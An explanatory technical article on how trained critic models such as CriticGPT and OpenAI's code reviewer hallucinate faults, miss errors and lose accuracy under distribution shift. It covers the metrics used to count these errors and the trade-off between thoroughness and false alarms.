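# Hallucination and generalisation failures in trained critic models, and their limits as evaluators

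## What a trained critic is and how its errors are counted

Language models now produce more code, proofs and prose than people can check by hand, so developers use other language models to do some of the checking. A trained critic is a language model that has had extra training to find faults in another model's output or to grade it. A judge is a critic whose main output is a score or a choice between two answers, and a verifier is a critic that decides whether a solution or proof is correct. Critics report faults that do not exist and miss real ones, and they often lose accuracy on material unlike their training data.

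### What goes in, what comes out, and what it is for

A critic takes in a question and an answer and produces a critique (a written account of the faults it finds), a verdict (a score, or a decision that the answer is sound or flawed), or both. In a simple example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the question is a request to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king, and the answer is that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the answer is flawed, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

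Many judges compare two answers instead of examining one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V), where the judge takes a question Q and two responses and returns a verdict V and, optionally, an explanation C. If the judge omits C, its user has no explanation to check. When it gives both, a common failure is a correct verdict with a wrong explanation.

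People use critics in three ways. The first is to help human graders, who read the critique before they rate the answer. The second is to score benchmarks. A theorem can have many valid proofs, so a proof can't be graded by comparing it with an answer key. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a verifier on expert annotations and used its verdicts as the benchmark's scores. The third is to serve as a reward model, whose scores are used to train another model.

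The harm an error does depends on the critic's role. A human grader can dismiss an invented fault in a few minutes, but a lenient verifier inflates the scores on a whole benchmark. Training against a faulty reward model can push the model being trained towards answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues from OpenAI's experience that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a reward model for code but not in a reviewer whose comments developers read.

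"Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. This prediction is a single number used to steady the actor's training, and it does not describe what is wrong with an output. Both kinds of critic can appear in one project. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes training CriticGPT, a critic of code, with PPO, an algorithm that normally relies on a value-predicting critic.

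### How developers train a critic

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. Developers collect good critiques or verdicts, written by people or by a stronger "teacher" model, and adjust the critic until it gives those examples a high probability.

In preference training, developers supply a better and a worse output for the same input, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, does this without a separate reward model.

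In reinforcement learning, the critic generates its own critiques and verdicts, each of which receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a model that predicts human ratings or from checking the verdict against a known label.

All three methods can start from the same labelled data. In the usual recipe, as Singh and colleagues describe it, a teacher model writes several judgements of each item, which are marked correct or incorrect against the known label. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct judgements, while DPO uses pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning can skip the teacher because it needs only the items and their labels, but a reward that depends on the verdict alone gives the critic no incentive to get its reasons right.

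### Where the idea came from

Today's critics descend directly from the June 2022 work of Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They wanted a way to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to judge unaided, but tested it on summarising one aspect of a passage, which people can judge. Using only supervised fine-tuning, they trained the same model to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw.

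Their main experiment asked people to list everything wrong with a summary. Those who also saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more faults. In summaries written to be deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without help. The summary's author judged about the same share of critiques valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so over a quarter were judged invalid in either condition.

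Saunders and colleagues also described a gap between how well a model detects poor answers and how well it points out what is wrong with them. To measure it, they drew two answers from the model and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own prediction of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used the model's critiques, with a person (or, on artificial tasks, a program) deciding whether each critique was valid. If the predictions pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has information that its critiques leave out. The predictions did better on summarisation and a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test. The gap on summarisation stayed about the same size in larger models.

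Saunders and colleagues point out that the predictor might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without having found any. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the model fails to report flaws it has detected.

Saunders and colleagues required their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to indicate whether a critique was worth asking for. A critic instructed this way can only quibble with a perfect answer or invent a flaw in it. They admit that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

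### Counting errors in the critique

A *hallucinated fault* is a fault that the critic reports but the answer does not contain. A *nitpick* is a true but trivial complaint. The distinction matters because a nitpick wastes the reader's time, while a hallucinated fault can lead the reader to change something that worked. A *missed error* is a real fault that the critique leaves out.

A critic's fault-finding is measured by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall* is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If an answer has four real faults and a critic reports five, of which three are real, its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Reporting more faults usually raises a critic's recall and lowers its precision.

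Both definitions assume a complete list of the real faults, which nobody has for real code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that each have one known defect. A reviewer may find a second, genuine bug that nobody has labelled, and a strict count would treat that comment as a mistake. The paper therefore reports how often a reviewer finds the known defect and, separately, what share of its comments are useful. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. "Useful" is a looser standard than precision, since it includes style suggestions that another study might count as nitpicks.

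Proof checking has the same problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports the average number of false errors per proof, but for research papers the only labelled errors are those the papers' authors disclosed. Its false-error figure for those papers is an upper bound because some of the errors counted as false may be real but undisclosed.

### Counting errors in the verdict

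For verdicts the bookkeeping is simpler. A sound answer judged flawed is a *false alarm*, and a flawed answer judged sound is again a missed error. Two rates describe the critic:

- the acceptance rate on sound answers, A, which proof papers call the true positive rate or TPR;
- the rejection rate on flawed answers, R, which they call the true negative rate or TNR.

*Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of A and R, 2AR / (A + R). Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. Balanced F1 is low if either A or R is low. A verifier that accepts everything has A = 100% and R = 0%, which gives a plain average of 50% but a balanced F1 of zero.

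Real models come close to that extreme. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on individual steps of competition-level proofs. GPT-4.1, a general model not specially trained as a critic, had a plain average of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%. Only rates of roughly 98% and 14% fit both figures. The paper found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct, so the 14% must be the share of wrong steps that GPT-4.1 caught.

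A critic can reach the right verdict by citing a hallucinated fault. Some researchers therefore add meta-verification, a second check of whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. When Kong and colleagues required good reasons as well as the right verdict, the average rejection rate on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points across the models they tested. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a safeguard that takes less work. Its stricter measure gives a verifier credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if the verifier names the first wrong step.

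The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome a paper counts as positive. In code review the positive is usually a reported bug, so a false positive is a false alarm. In proof checking the positive is often a valid proof, and Kong and colleagues accordingly use "false positive" for a bad proof that the verifier accepted. Usage also varies within each field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses the phrase for valid proofs that were rejected, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) calls the rejection of correct code a false negative.

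| What happened | Name | If "positive" means flawed | If "positive" means sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer judged flawed | False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| Flawed answer judged sound | Missed error | False negative | False positive |

### Why the share of flawed answers matters

A and R describe the critic, but how far a user can trust a flag also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. In a made-up example, a critic reads 1,000 answers and flags 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones.

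| Flawed answers in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

When half the answers are flawed, 400 of the critic's 500 flags are right, but when only a tenth are flawed, the same critic is right in just 80 of 260 flags. In general, if s is the share of answers that are flawed, the share of correct flags is sR / (sR + (1 − s)(1 − A)). Acceptances become more reliable as flawed answers become rarer. One accepted answer in five is flawed when half of all answers are, compared with fewer than 3% when a tenth are.

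Developers often train critics on data with many flaws, because sound answers teach a critic little about finding faults. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, made exactly half of the answers wrong in their artificial tasks. In use, a critic may face any proportion of flawed answers. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 that Pandit and colleagues had experts mark, only 4 were correct throughout. A better answering model produces fewer flawed answers, so if a critic catches flaws and wrongly flags sound answers at fixed rates, a larger share of its alarms on that model's work will be false.

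The same arithmetic distorts benchmark scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a share θ of answers is sound, a judge will on average accept a share p = (A + R − 1)θ + (1 − R), where A is the share of sound answers it accepts and R is the share of flawed answers it rejects. If A and R are both 80% and θ is 90%, p is 74%, so the judge reports 26% of answers as flawed when only 10% are. If θ is 50% instead, the false alarms and missed errors happen to cancel, and the raw score is correct.

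If A and R are known, the formula can be rearranged to give the true rate, θ = (p + R − 1) / (A + R − 1), which here is 0.54 / 0.6, or 90%. Estimating A and R requires a set of answers that people have also labelled. In one of the settings Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labels bring the uncertainty interval under ten percentage points. This corrects only the average. The 180 false alarms in the example remain, so the correction doesn't help anyone acting on individual flags.

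It also depends on A and R staying the same on the new material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions against assuming that one set of measured rates applies to every model being compared, because a modest remaining bias can rank the worse model higher when two are nearly tied.

### When the critic's own rates change

A distribution shift is a difference between the material a critic trained on and the material people use it on. A shift can change A and R themselves. There are several kinds of shift, and they need different tests.

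The task or scoring format can change after training. A judge that learned to choose the better of two chat replies may have to score a single reply out of five or check a statement against a source.

A judge's task can stay the same while the questions, or the models that answer them, change. Singh and colleagues separate these two changes by treating the judge's input as a question drawn from one distribution and a response drawn from another. An experimenter can then vary one and hold the other fixed, for example by pairing old questions with answers from a newer model, or new questions with answers from the same model as before.

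Critics can also score much lower in real use than on benchmarks. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five language models as code reviewers and reports an F1 of 0.847 on synthetic samples and 0.066 on real pull requests. Much of the drop seems to come from the size of the change under review, since F1 fell fifteenfold between small and large changes. Some of it may also come from correct reports being counted as false positives, if the real pull requests contain bugs that nobody had labelled.

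In practice, several shifts tend to occur together. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, a critic that scores a solution step by step. Its balanced F1 for finding the first wrong step was 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder questions and stronger answering models, and 78.5% of its questions are open-ended, against about 10% in ProcessBench. Any of these differences could account for the 41-point drop, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

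## CriticGPT and the invented bugs in its reviews

In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT read short pieces of Python without seeing the rest of the code base, and Trębacz and colleagues, who describe the reviewer OpenAI later put into production, call CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment in practice. The study is still a good first case because it measured invented bugs as well as real ones and introduced a way to trade off catching more real bugs against inventing fewer.

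OpenAI wanted the critic to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), explains that as the answers get better, the remaining mistakes get subtler and graders miss more of them. If a grader believes a bug that the critic invented, they mark down a sound answer, and the mistaken grade becomes training data.

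### Training on planted bugs

To make most of the training data, contractors took ChatGPT answers that consisted mainly of Python code, inserted subtle bugs, and described the bugs as if they had just caught them in a review. McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return n separate empty lists. The original code builds a new list n times. The altered version, `[[]] * n`, is shorter and runs without an error, but it builds one list and repeats a reference to it n times, so adding an item to any of the lists adds it to all of them.

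The contractor then checked that the bug was hard for a machine to find by running an existing critic on the altered code three times. The bug qualified if the critic missed it at least once. Even a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time would miss it at least once in 49% of cases, assuming the three attempts are independent (1 − 0.8³). OpenAI also didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. During the project, OpenAI twice replaced the critic that contractors tested against, so some of the planted bugs target weaknesses in ChatGPT and others target weaknesses in an early CriticGPT.

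Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug;
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem;
- whether it contained at least one nitpick;
- whether it contained at least one "fake problem", the form's term for a hallucinated fault;
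- how concise it was;
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three.

The rest of the procedure resembles ChatGPT's training. A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly. Saunders and colleagues had used only supervised fine-tuning for their 2022 critic.

On the rating form, raters recorded whether a critique contained a fake problem, but not how many it contained. A critique with one invented problem among six comments therefore gets the same mark as a critique whose only comment is invented. The study's hallucination rates are the share of critiques containing a fake problem, so they don't measure precision. The critic's reward came from the overall ranking. OpenAI told raters to favour accurate and concise critiques that avoid nitpicks, but an invented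 bug could lower a critique's ranking only if the rater recognised it as invented.

McAleese and colleagues don't state how many examples they used, but dividing the totals by the averages in their table of text lengths gives roughly 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. The model-written critiques of altered code averaged 310 tokens (word fragments), compared with 126 for the contractors' descriptions of their own bugs, and longer critiques more often contain something false.

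### Why planted bugs helped the raters agree

A simpler method would have been to collect critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers and ask people which critique was best. McAleese and colleagues argue against relying on this because raters may prefer a critique for its style. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim about, say, a Python library they have never used, and may miss a serious bug that the critique leaves out. They add that many ordinary answers contain no serious bug.

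Raters who are given a description of a planted bug know that the code contains it, so they can start comparing two critiques by checking whether each one mentions it. Two raters will usually agree on this. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was clearly higher for the question about the planted bug than for the questions about completeness, nitpicks and fake problems.

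Agreement on which of two critiques was better overall was also low for poorly rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug, and much higher for code with a planted bug and a description of it. But the planted bugs were more severe on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

Critics trained only on unaltered code, without planted bugs, did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreements among raters had made the reward model unreliable. GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored the critics in this comparison.

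Planting bugs gives raters a reference for judging recall, but they have no equivalent reference for judging false claims. To answer the fake-problem question, a rater had to check every comment unaided, and the lower agreement on that question suggests that this was hard. The critic's training signal was probably more reliable for finding real bugs than for not inventing them. The hallucination rates in the results have the same weakness, because they are based on ratings by contractors from the same pool.

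The team also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, to check that superficial traces of the edits, such as a change of style, didn't give the planted bugs away. Small models did badly and performance improved steadily with size, as one would expect if detecting the edits takes some understanding of the code.

McAleese and colleagues also used these classifiers to re-examine a gap that Saunders and colleagues had described, in which a model's prediction that an answer is flawed can carry information missing from its critiques. On code, critics often caught bugs that the classifier missed. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score is therefore a poor guide to how much a critic could find, and McAleese and colleagues left the question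 of the gap open.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Training made CriticGPT raise fewer issues than ChatGPT did with the same instructions, but a larger share of those issues were real. To get longer critiques without retraining, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Like any beam search, it writes a text in stages and keeps only the few best drafts at each stage, but it also forces the critic to keep finding things to comment on.

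In the critiques, each comment follows a quotation from the code, which the critic opens with three backticks. The search uses this format as follows.

1. The search adds the three backticks itself, so the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. It does this four times, which gives four draft critiques.
2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the search keeps the best two.
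3. The search removes the end marker from each of the two survivors, along with any closing paragraph that has no quotation in it. It adds three backticks again, forcing the critic to quote and comment on something further, and generates four continuations of each draft.
4. The scoring, selection and continuation repeat until there have been four rounds in all.
5. The search goes back over every draft from every round and picks the one with the highest value of reward score + (length bonus × number of quotations).

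The first round produces 4 drafts. Each of the three later rounds produces four continuations for each of two surviving drafts, or 8 in total. The final step therefore ranks 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.

The length bonus sets the balance between thoroughness and accuracy. In a made-up example, one draft has two comments and a score of 1.0 from the reward model, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short draft has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long draft does, 1.9 to 1.6. A larger bonus therefore favours drafts with more comments, even if their reward model scores are lower.

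McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques with two, three, four and five comments on average. Unless they say otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the four-comment setting.

True and false comments earn the same bonus. Only the reward model screens out invented bugs, and it learned to recognise them from raters who often disagreed about them. The critic must also find fault with each passage it is forced to quote, so once it has reported every bug it can detect, it can add only trivia and guesses. A higher bonus therefore makes the critic report more real bugs and more spurious ones.

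McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the project, between models as well as between settings. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones.

A better critic can still offer a better trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy. The team ran the same search, with the same reward model, on critiques from ChatGPT. These became more thorough, averaging four to seven comments, but no setting made them as accurate as CriticGPT's. The reward model evidently couldn't compensate for a critic that produced too many bad comments.

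Nobody knows which setting is best for grading ChatGPT's answers. Finding out would mean collecting a separate set of human ratings at each setting, training a model on each set and comparing the models, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They assume instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but note that this could fail because critics may introduce consistent biases of their own into people's ratings.

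### More bugs found and more bugs invented

The study tested critics on two sets of code. One contained planted bugs that the team had held back from training, and the other contained natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a grader had already noticed. For comparison, contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult documentation, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

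On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share of comparisons won by the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals look tight partly because they are 69% intervals, about half as wide as the 95% intervals that most fields report. All three results would stay above 50% with 95% intervals. The near-tie between the first and third rows has caused some confusion, because the paper's summary correctly gives 63% for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI's announcement, also correctly, gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

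The lead over people was larger on planted bugs, where raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did, even though contractors had chosen the bugs partly because a critic sometimes missed them. However, CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs. By the paper's rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times the computing power for initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate on these bugs by making ChatGPT bigger.

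McAleese and colleagues looked into why the contractors did worse. The main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. The next reasons were gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of some bugs. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform the models.

CriticGPT produced nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than the human contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart without giving the values, and describes CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high".

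Both test sets consist of code with a known bug, so the study cannot measure how often CriticGPT finds fault with sound code. That would be the most useful figure to have for a critic trained mostly on deliberately broken code.

The team also tried to reduce the invented bugs by giving contractors CriticGPT's critiques as drafts to edit. The contractors mostly filtered the comments, keeping them unchanged or deleting them more often than they reworded them or added their own.

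Contractors who had CriticGPT's draft wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors without it. These human-AI teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. On natural bugs, the teams did better than CriticGPT could at any setting of the length bonus, since every setting that made it as thorough as the teams also made it invent more bugs.

However, raters didn't prefer the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's. They chose the teams' critiques over those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT's in 62.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The teams invented fewer bugs, but raters may have given this little weight or not noticed all the inventions. If they missed some, the reported hallucination rates would be too low.

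People working from CriticGPT's draft reported more invented bugs than people working alone, so they failed to filter out some that they would never have come up with themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after seeing a hallucinated fault.

### Checking the comments on an encryption answer

An appendix to the paper prints several of CriticGPT's critiques in full, including one that, according to the paper, contains at least one invented bug. The code it reviews comes from an earlier experiment on whether AI assistance makes people's code less secure, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The experiment had 47 participants, and the task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a given string with a given key and one to decrypt it.

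The human-written answer uses PyCryptodome, an encryption library, and begins with `from Crypto.Cipher import AES`, which loads a standard cipher. CriticGPT flagged this line as a problem. According to its comment, the library's preferred import name is `Cryptodome`, and importing from `Crypto` risks a clash with PyCrypto, an older, insecure library that uses the same name.

PyCryptodome's *Installation* page contradicts the first half of this. The `pycryptodome` package installs under the name `Crypto`, which is the name the answer uses. The name `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate package, `pycryptodomex`. A programmer who followed the comment and changed only the import line would break a working program, because the `Cryptodome` module would not be installed.

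The second half is partly true. The two libraries interfere with each other if both are present, and the installation page recommends the `Crypto` version only for programs that run in an isolated environment. PyCryptodome's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a clash in which a leftover piece of the old library takes priority over its replacement and causes an error. But nothing in the answer suggests that the old library is present, and a commenter in the GitHub thread *Make importable from Crypto and Cryptodome by default* notes that PyCrypto has been unmaintained since 2014.

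This comment is the most likely candidate for the invented bug, but it is hard to classify. A rater who knew the library might call it a fake problem because the claim about the name is false, or a nitpick because the clash is possible but unlikely. A rater who didn't know the library would see a specific, confident warning about security and might well count it in the critique's favour. This helps explain why raters agreed less about fake problems than about planted bugs.

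In its next comment, CriticGPT objected that the code did nothing with the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message on the way. The line that encrypts the message, `c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)`, calls a function that returns both the encrypted message and the tag. The answer keeps the encrypted message and assigns the tag to an underscore, which is how Python programmers mark a value they intend to ignore.

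Here the critic was right. The answer uses EAX encryption, and PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* lists EAX among the modes that require the sender to deliver the tag with the message. Without the tag, the recipient can decrypt a message but can't tell whether it is the one that was sent. Perry and colleagues graded solutions with unauthenticated messages as only partially secure, and describe a participant who made this mistake after an AI assistant supplied code that left out the tag.

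The critique also missed a fault that a user would run into sooner than either of these. The task asks for functions that handle a string, but `encrypt_and_digest` accepts only bytes, the raw form in which computers store text. The answer passes its input in without converting it, so a user who supplies an ordinary Python string gets an error. CriticGPT did catch a similar problem in another participant's solution to the same task, where it correctly pointed out that the decryption function returned bytes when the user would expect text.

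In another of the printed critiques, the task was to open files only if they are inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, would pass this test, and so would a symlink, a file that redirects to another location. It recommended using `os.path.commonpath` instead, but that function fixes only the first fault, because it compares the text of the paths and doesn't follow links.

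CriticGPT then criticized the code for opening files only for reading, and warned that this could create vulnerabilities. Read-only access is, if anything, safer. McAleese and colleagues describe this critique as catching a vulnerability but overstating the severity of other issues. Overstating a problem is a milder failing than inventing one, but a reader who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to tell which has happened, because CriticGPT wrote about trivial, imaginary and serious faults in the same urgent tone.

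### Beyond planted bugs

CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs in Python, so it is unclear how well it would do on anything else. The most encouraging evidence comes from a test on ChatGPT's own training data. The team took many answers that a grader had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code, and had CriticGPT critique each one without the search procedure. When a critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise, when a second person graded "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

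The 6% and the 24% have different denominators, so they don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. The 6% is a share of all the flawless-rated answers in that exercise, while the 24% is a share of only those in which CriticGPT had identified a problem. Suppose there are 1,000 flawless-rated answers and the critic flags 250. Reviewers confirm a serious problem in 24% of the 250, or 60 answers, which is also how many second graders would find among all 1,000 at a rate of 6%. In that case the critic would have found no more errors than a second grader, although reviewers would have had to read only a quarter of the answers. If it had flagged all 1,000, the total would be 240 and the fourfold gain would be real. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share it flagged.

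Another difference was that one group of reviewers had a written critique arguing that the answer was flawed, while the other had only the answer. The critique may have helped some reviewers notice a real error and led others to accept an invented one. The experiment had no further check on which errors were real, and OpenAI's admission about mislabelled answers makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that some reviewers accepted invented errors.

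The result does show that CriticGPT's flags on non-code answers were far from random. Reviewers confirmed a serious problem in nearly a quarter of the flagged answers, even though a person had already rated those answers as perfect. The reward model also generalised to this material. When the team prioritised answers whose critiques it had scored highly, reviewers found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones. Some of the other 76% of flags may also have pointed out real faults that were too small to change the rating much.

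The evidence from code is less favourable. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and the paper reports that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted. Commenting on an error of a type that is rare in the training data seldom earns the critic a reward during training, and can lower its reward if raters see the comment as a nitpick. Some of CriticGPT's caution therefore came from ignoring the types of error that contractors hadn't thought to plant.

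On natural bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic but was trained with much more data and computing power. When the team trained a version of ChatGPT with amounts closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims. Training on planted bugs therefore did carry over to natural ones, but less completely than the results on planted bugs would suggest. Adding the search made CriticGPT more thorough on both kinds of bug.

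Even the natural bugs are relatively easy to find, since a grader had already caught each one. They also occur in short answers and can usually be traced to one place in the code. The study didn't cover bugs caused by interactions between several distant lines.

A further experiment directly tested whether critiques help people judge code correctly. The team collected difficult programming-competition problems and sampled ChatGPT solutions until each problem had one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions, with a critique of each from an early version of the critic, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running any code. Because the official tests determined which solution was correct, a persuasive but mistaken critique could not count as helpful.

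Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and having the critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that an imbalance of effort was the cause. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a single correct solution to problems this hard, while the critic had one attempt at each critique, with no search to improve it, and couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions.

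## OpenAI's production code reviewer and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI later deployed a code reviewer that comments on engineers' pull requests. Unlike the paid graders CriticGPT wrote for, these engineers are free to ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues, who described the reviewer in December 2025, argue that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, even if its findings are technically sound. The reviewer faces the same trade-off as CriticGPT between finding and inventing bugs, and OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision.

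Trębacz and colleagues use "false alarm" for a single mistaken comment, not for a verdict on a whole answer.

### Reading the repository and running the code

OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming released in September 2025, and later as part of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the same model writes code and reviews it. In a talk in November 2025, Trębacz said the extra training aimed to highlight issues that someone would want fixed, and had to treat code the same way whether a person or an AI agent had written it. OpenAI's accounts don't describe the training examples or the reward, so they explain much less about where the reviewer's errors come from than the CriticGPT paper does about CriticGPT's.

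Most earlier reviewers received only the diff (the lines a pull request changes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the repository and run the code and its tests. It also compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the diff does (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025).

Suppose a pull request changes a function so that it returns nothing in a case where it used to return an empty list. A reviewer with only the diff has to guess whether this breaks anything. A reviewer with the whole repository can look up every place that calls the function and run the tests, which may reveal a failure. If all the callers handle the new result correctly, it can drop the complaint. The extra access can therefore prevent false alarms as well as missed errors.

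OpenAI tested automated code review on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and experienced engineers rated each comment for correctness and importance. GPT-5, given its default prompt and only the diff, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further. Because GPT-5 gained repository access and the ability to run code together, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

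The engineers' ratings are uncertain too. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour of investigation that it was right, so a rater who stopped sooner would have recorded a correct comment as a false alarm.

### When a comment is worth posting

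Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for choosing which findings to report. The reviewer should favour findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment prevents. C(human verification) is the cost to the engineer of checking a comment, whether or not it is right, and C(false alarm) is the further damage if the comment is wrong.

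In a made-up case, a real bug would waste 60 minutes if nobody caught it, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the comment has a 50% chance of being right, it saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. At 25%, the result is 15 − 10 − 15, an average loss of 10 minutes. The break-even probability is (checking time + false-alarm time) / (time saved + false-alarm time), which here is 30/80, or 37.5%.

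The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake and how hard the comment is to check.

| Kind of comment | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Further minutes lost if wrong | Worth posting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Severe bug | 600 | 10 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary bug, hard to check | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Point of style | 5 | 10 | 20 | Never |

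The last row matches a remark by Trębacz and colleagues that a technically correct review comment can still have negative value, such as one flagging a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. By the same calculation, a reviewer should mention a possible security hole even when the warning is probably wrong.

OpenAI hasn't published the costs it assumes, and Trębacz and colleagues call their chosen balance "an opinionated guess". Users can change this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anywhere from only the most critical and certain problems to as many as possible. A team can also store its own guidelines in an AGENTS.md file in the repository.

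The rule works only if the reviewer's estimate of its own accuracy is about right. If comments it rates as 50% likely to be correct are correct only 30% of the time, the ordinary-bug comment that seemed to save 10 minutes loses 6 minutes on average.

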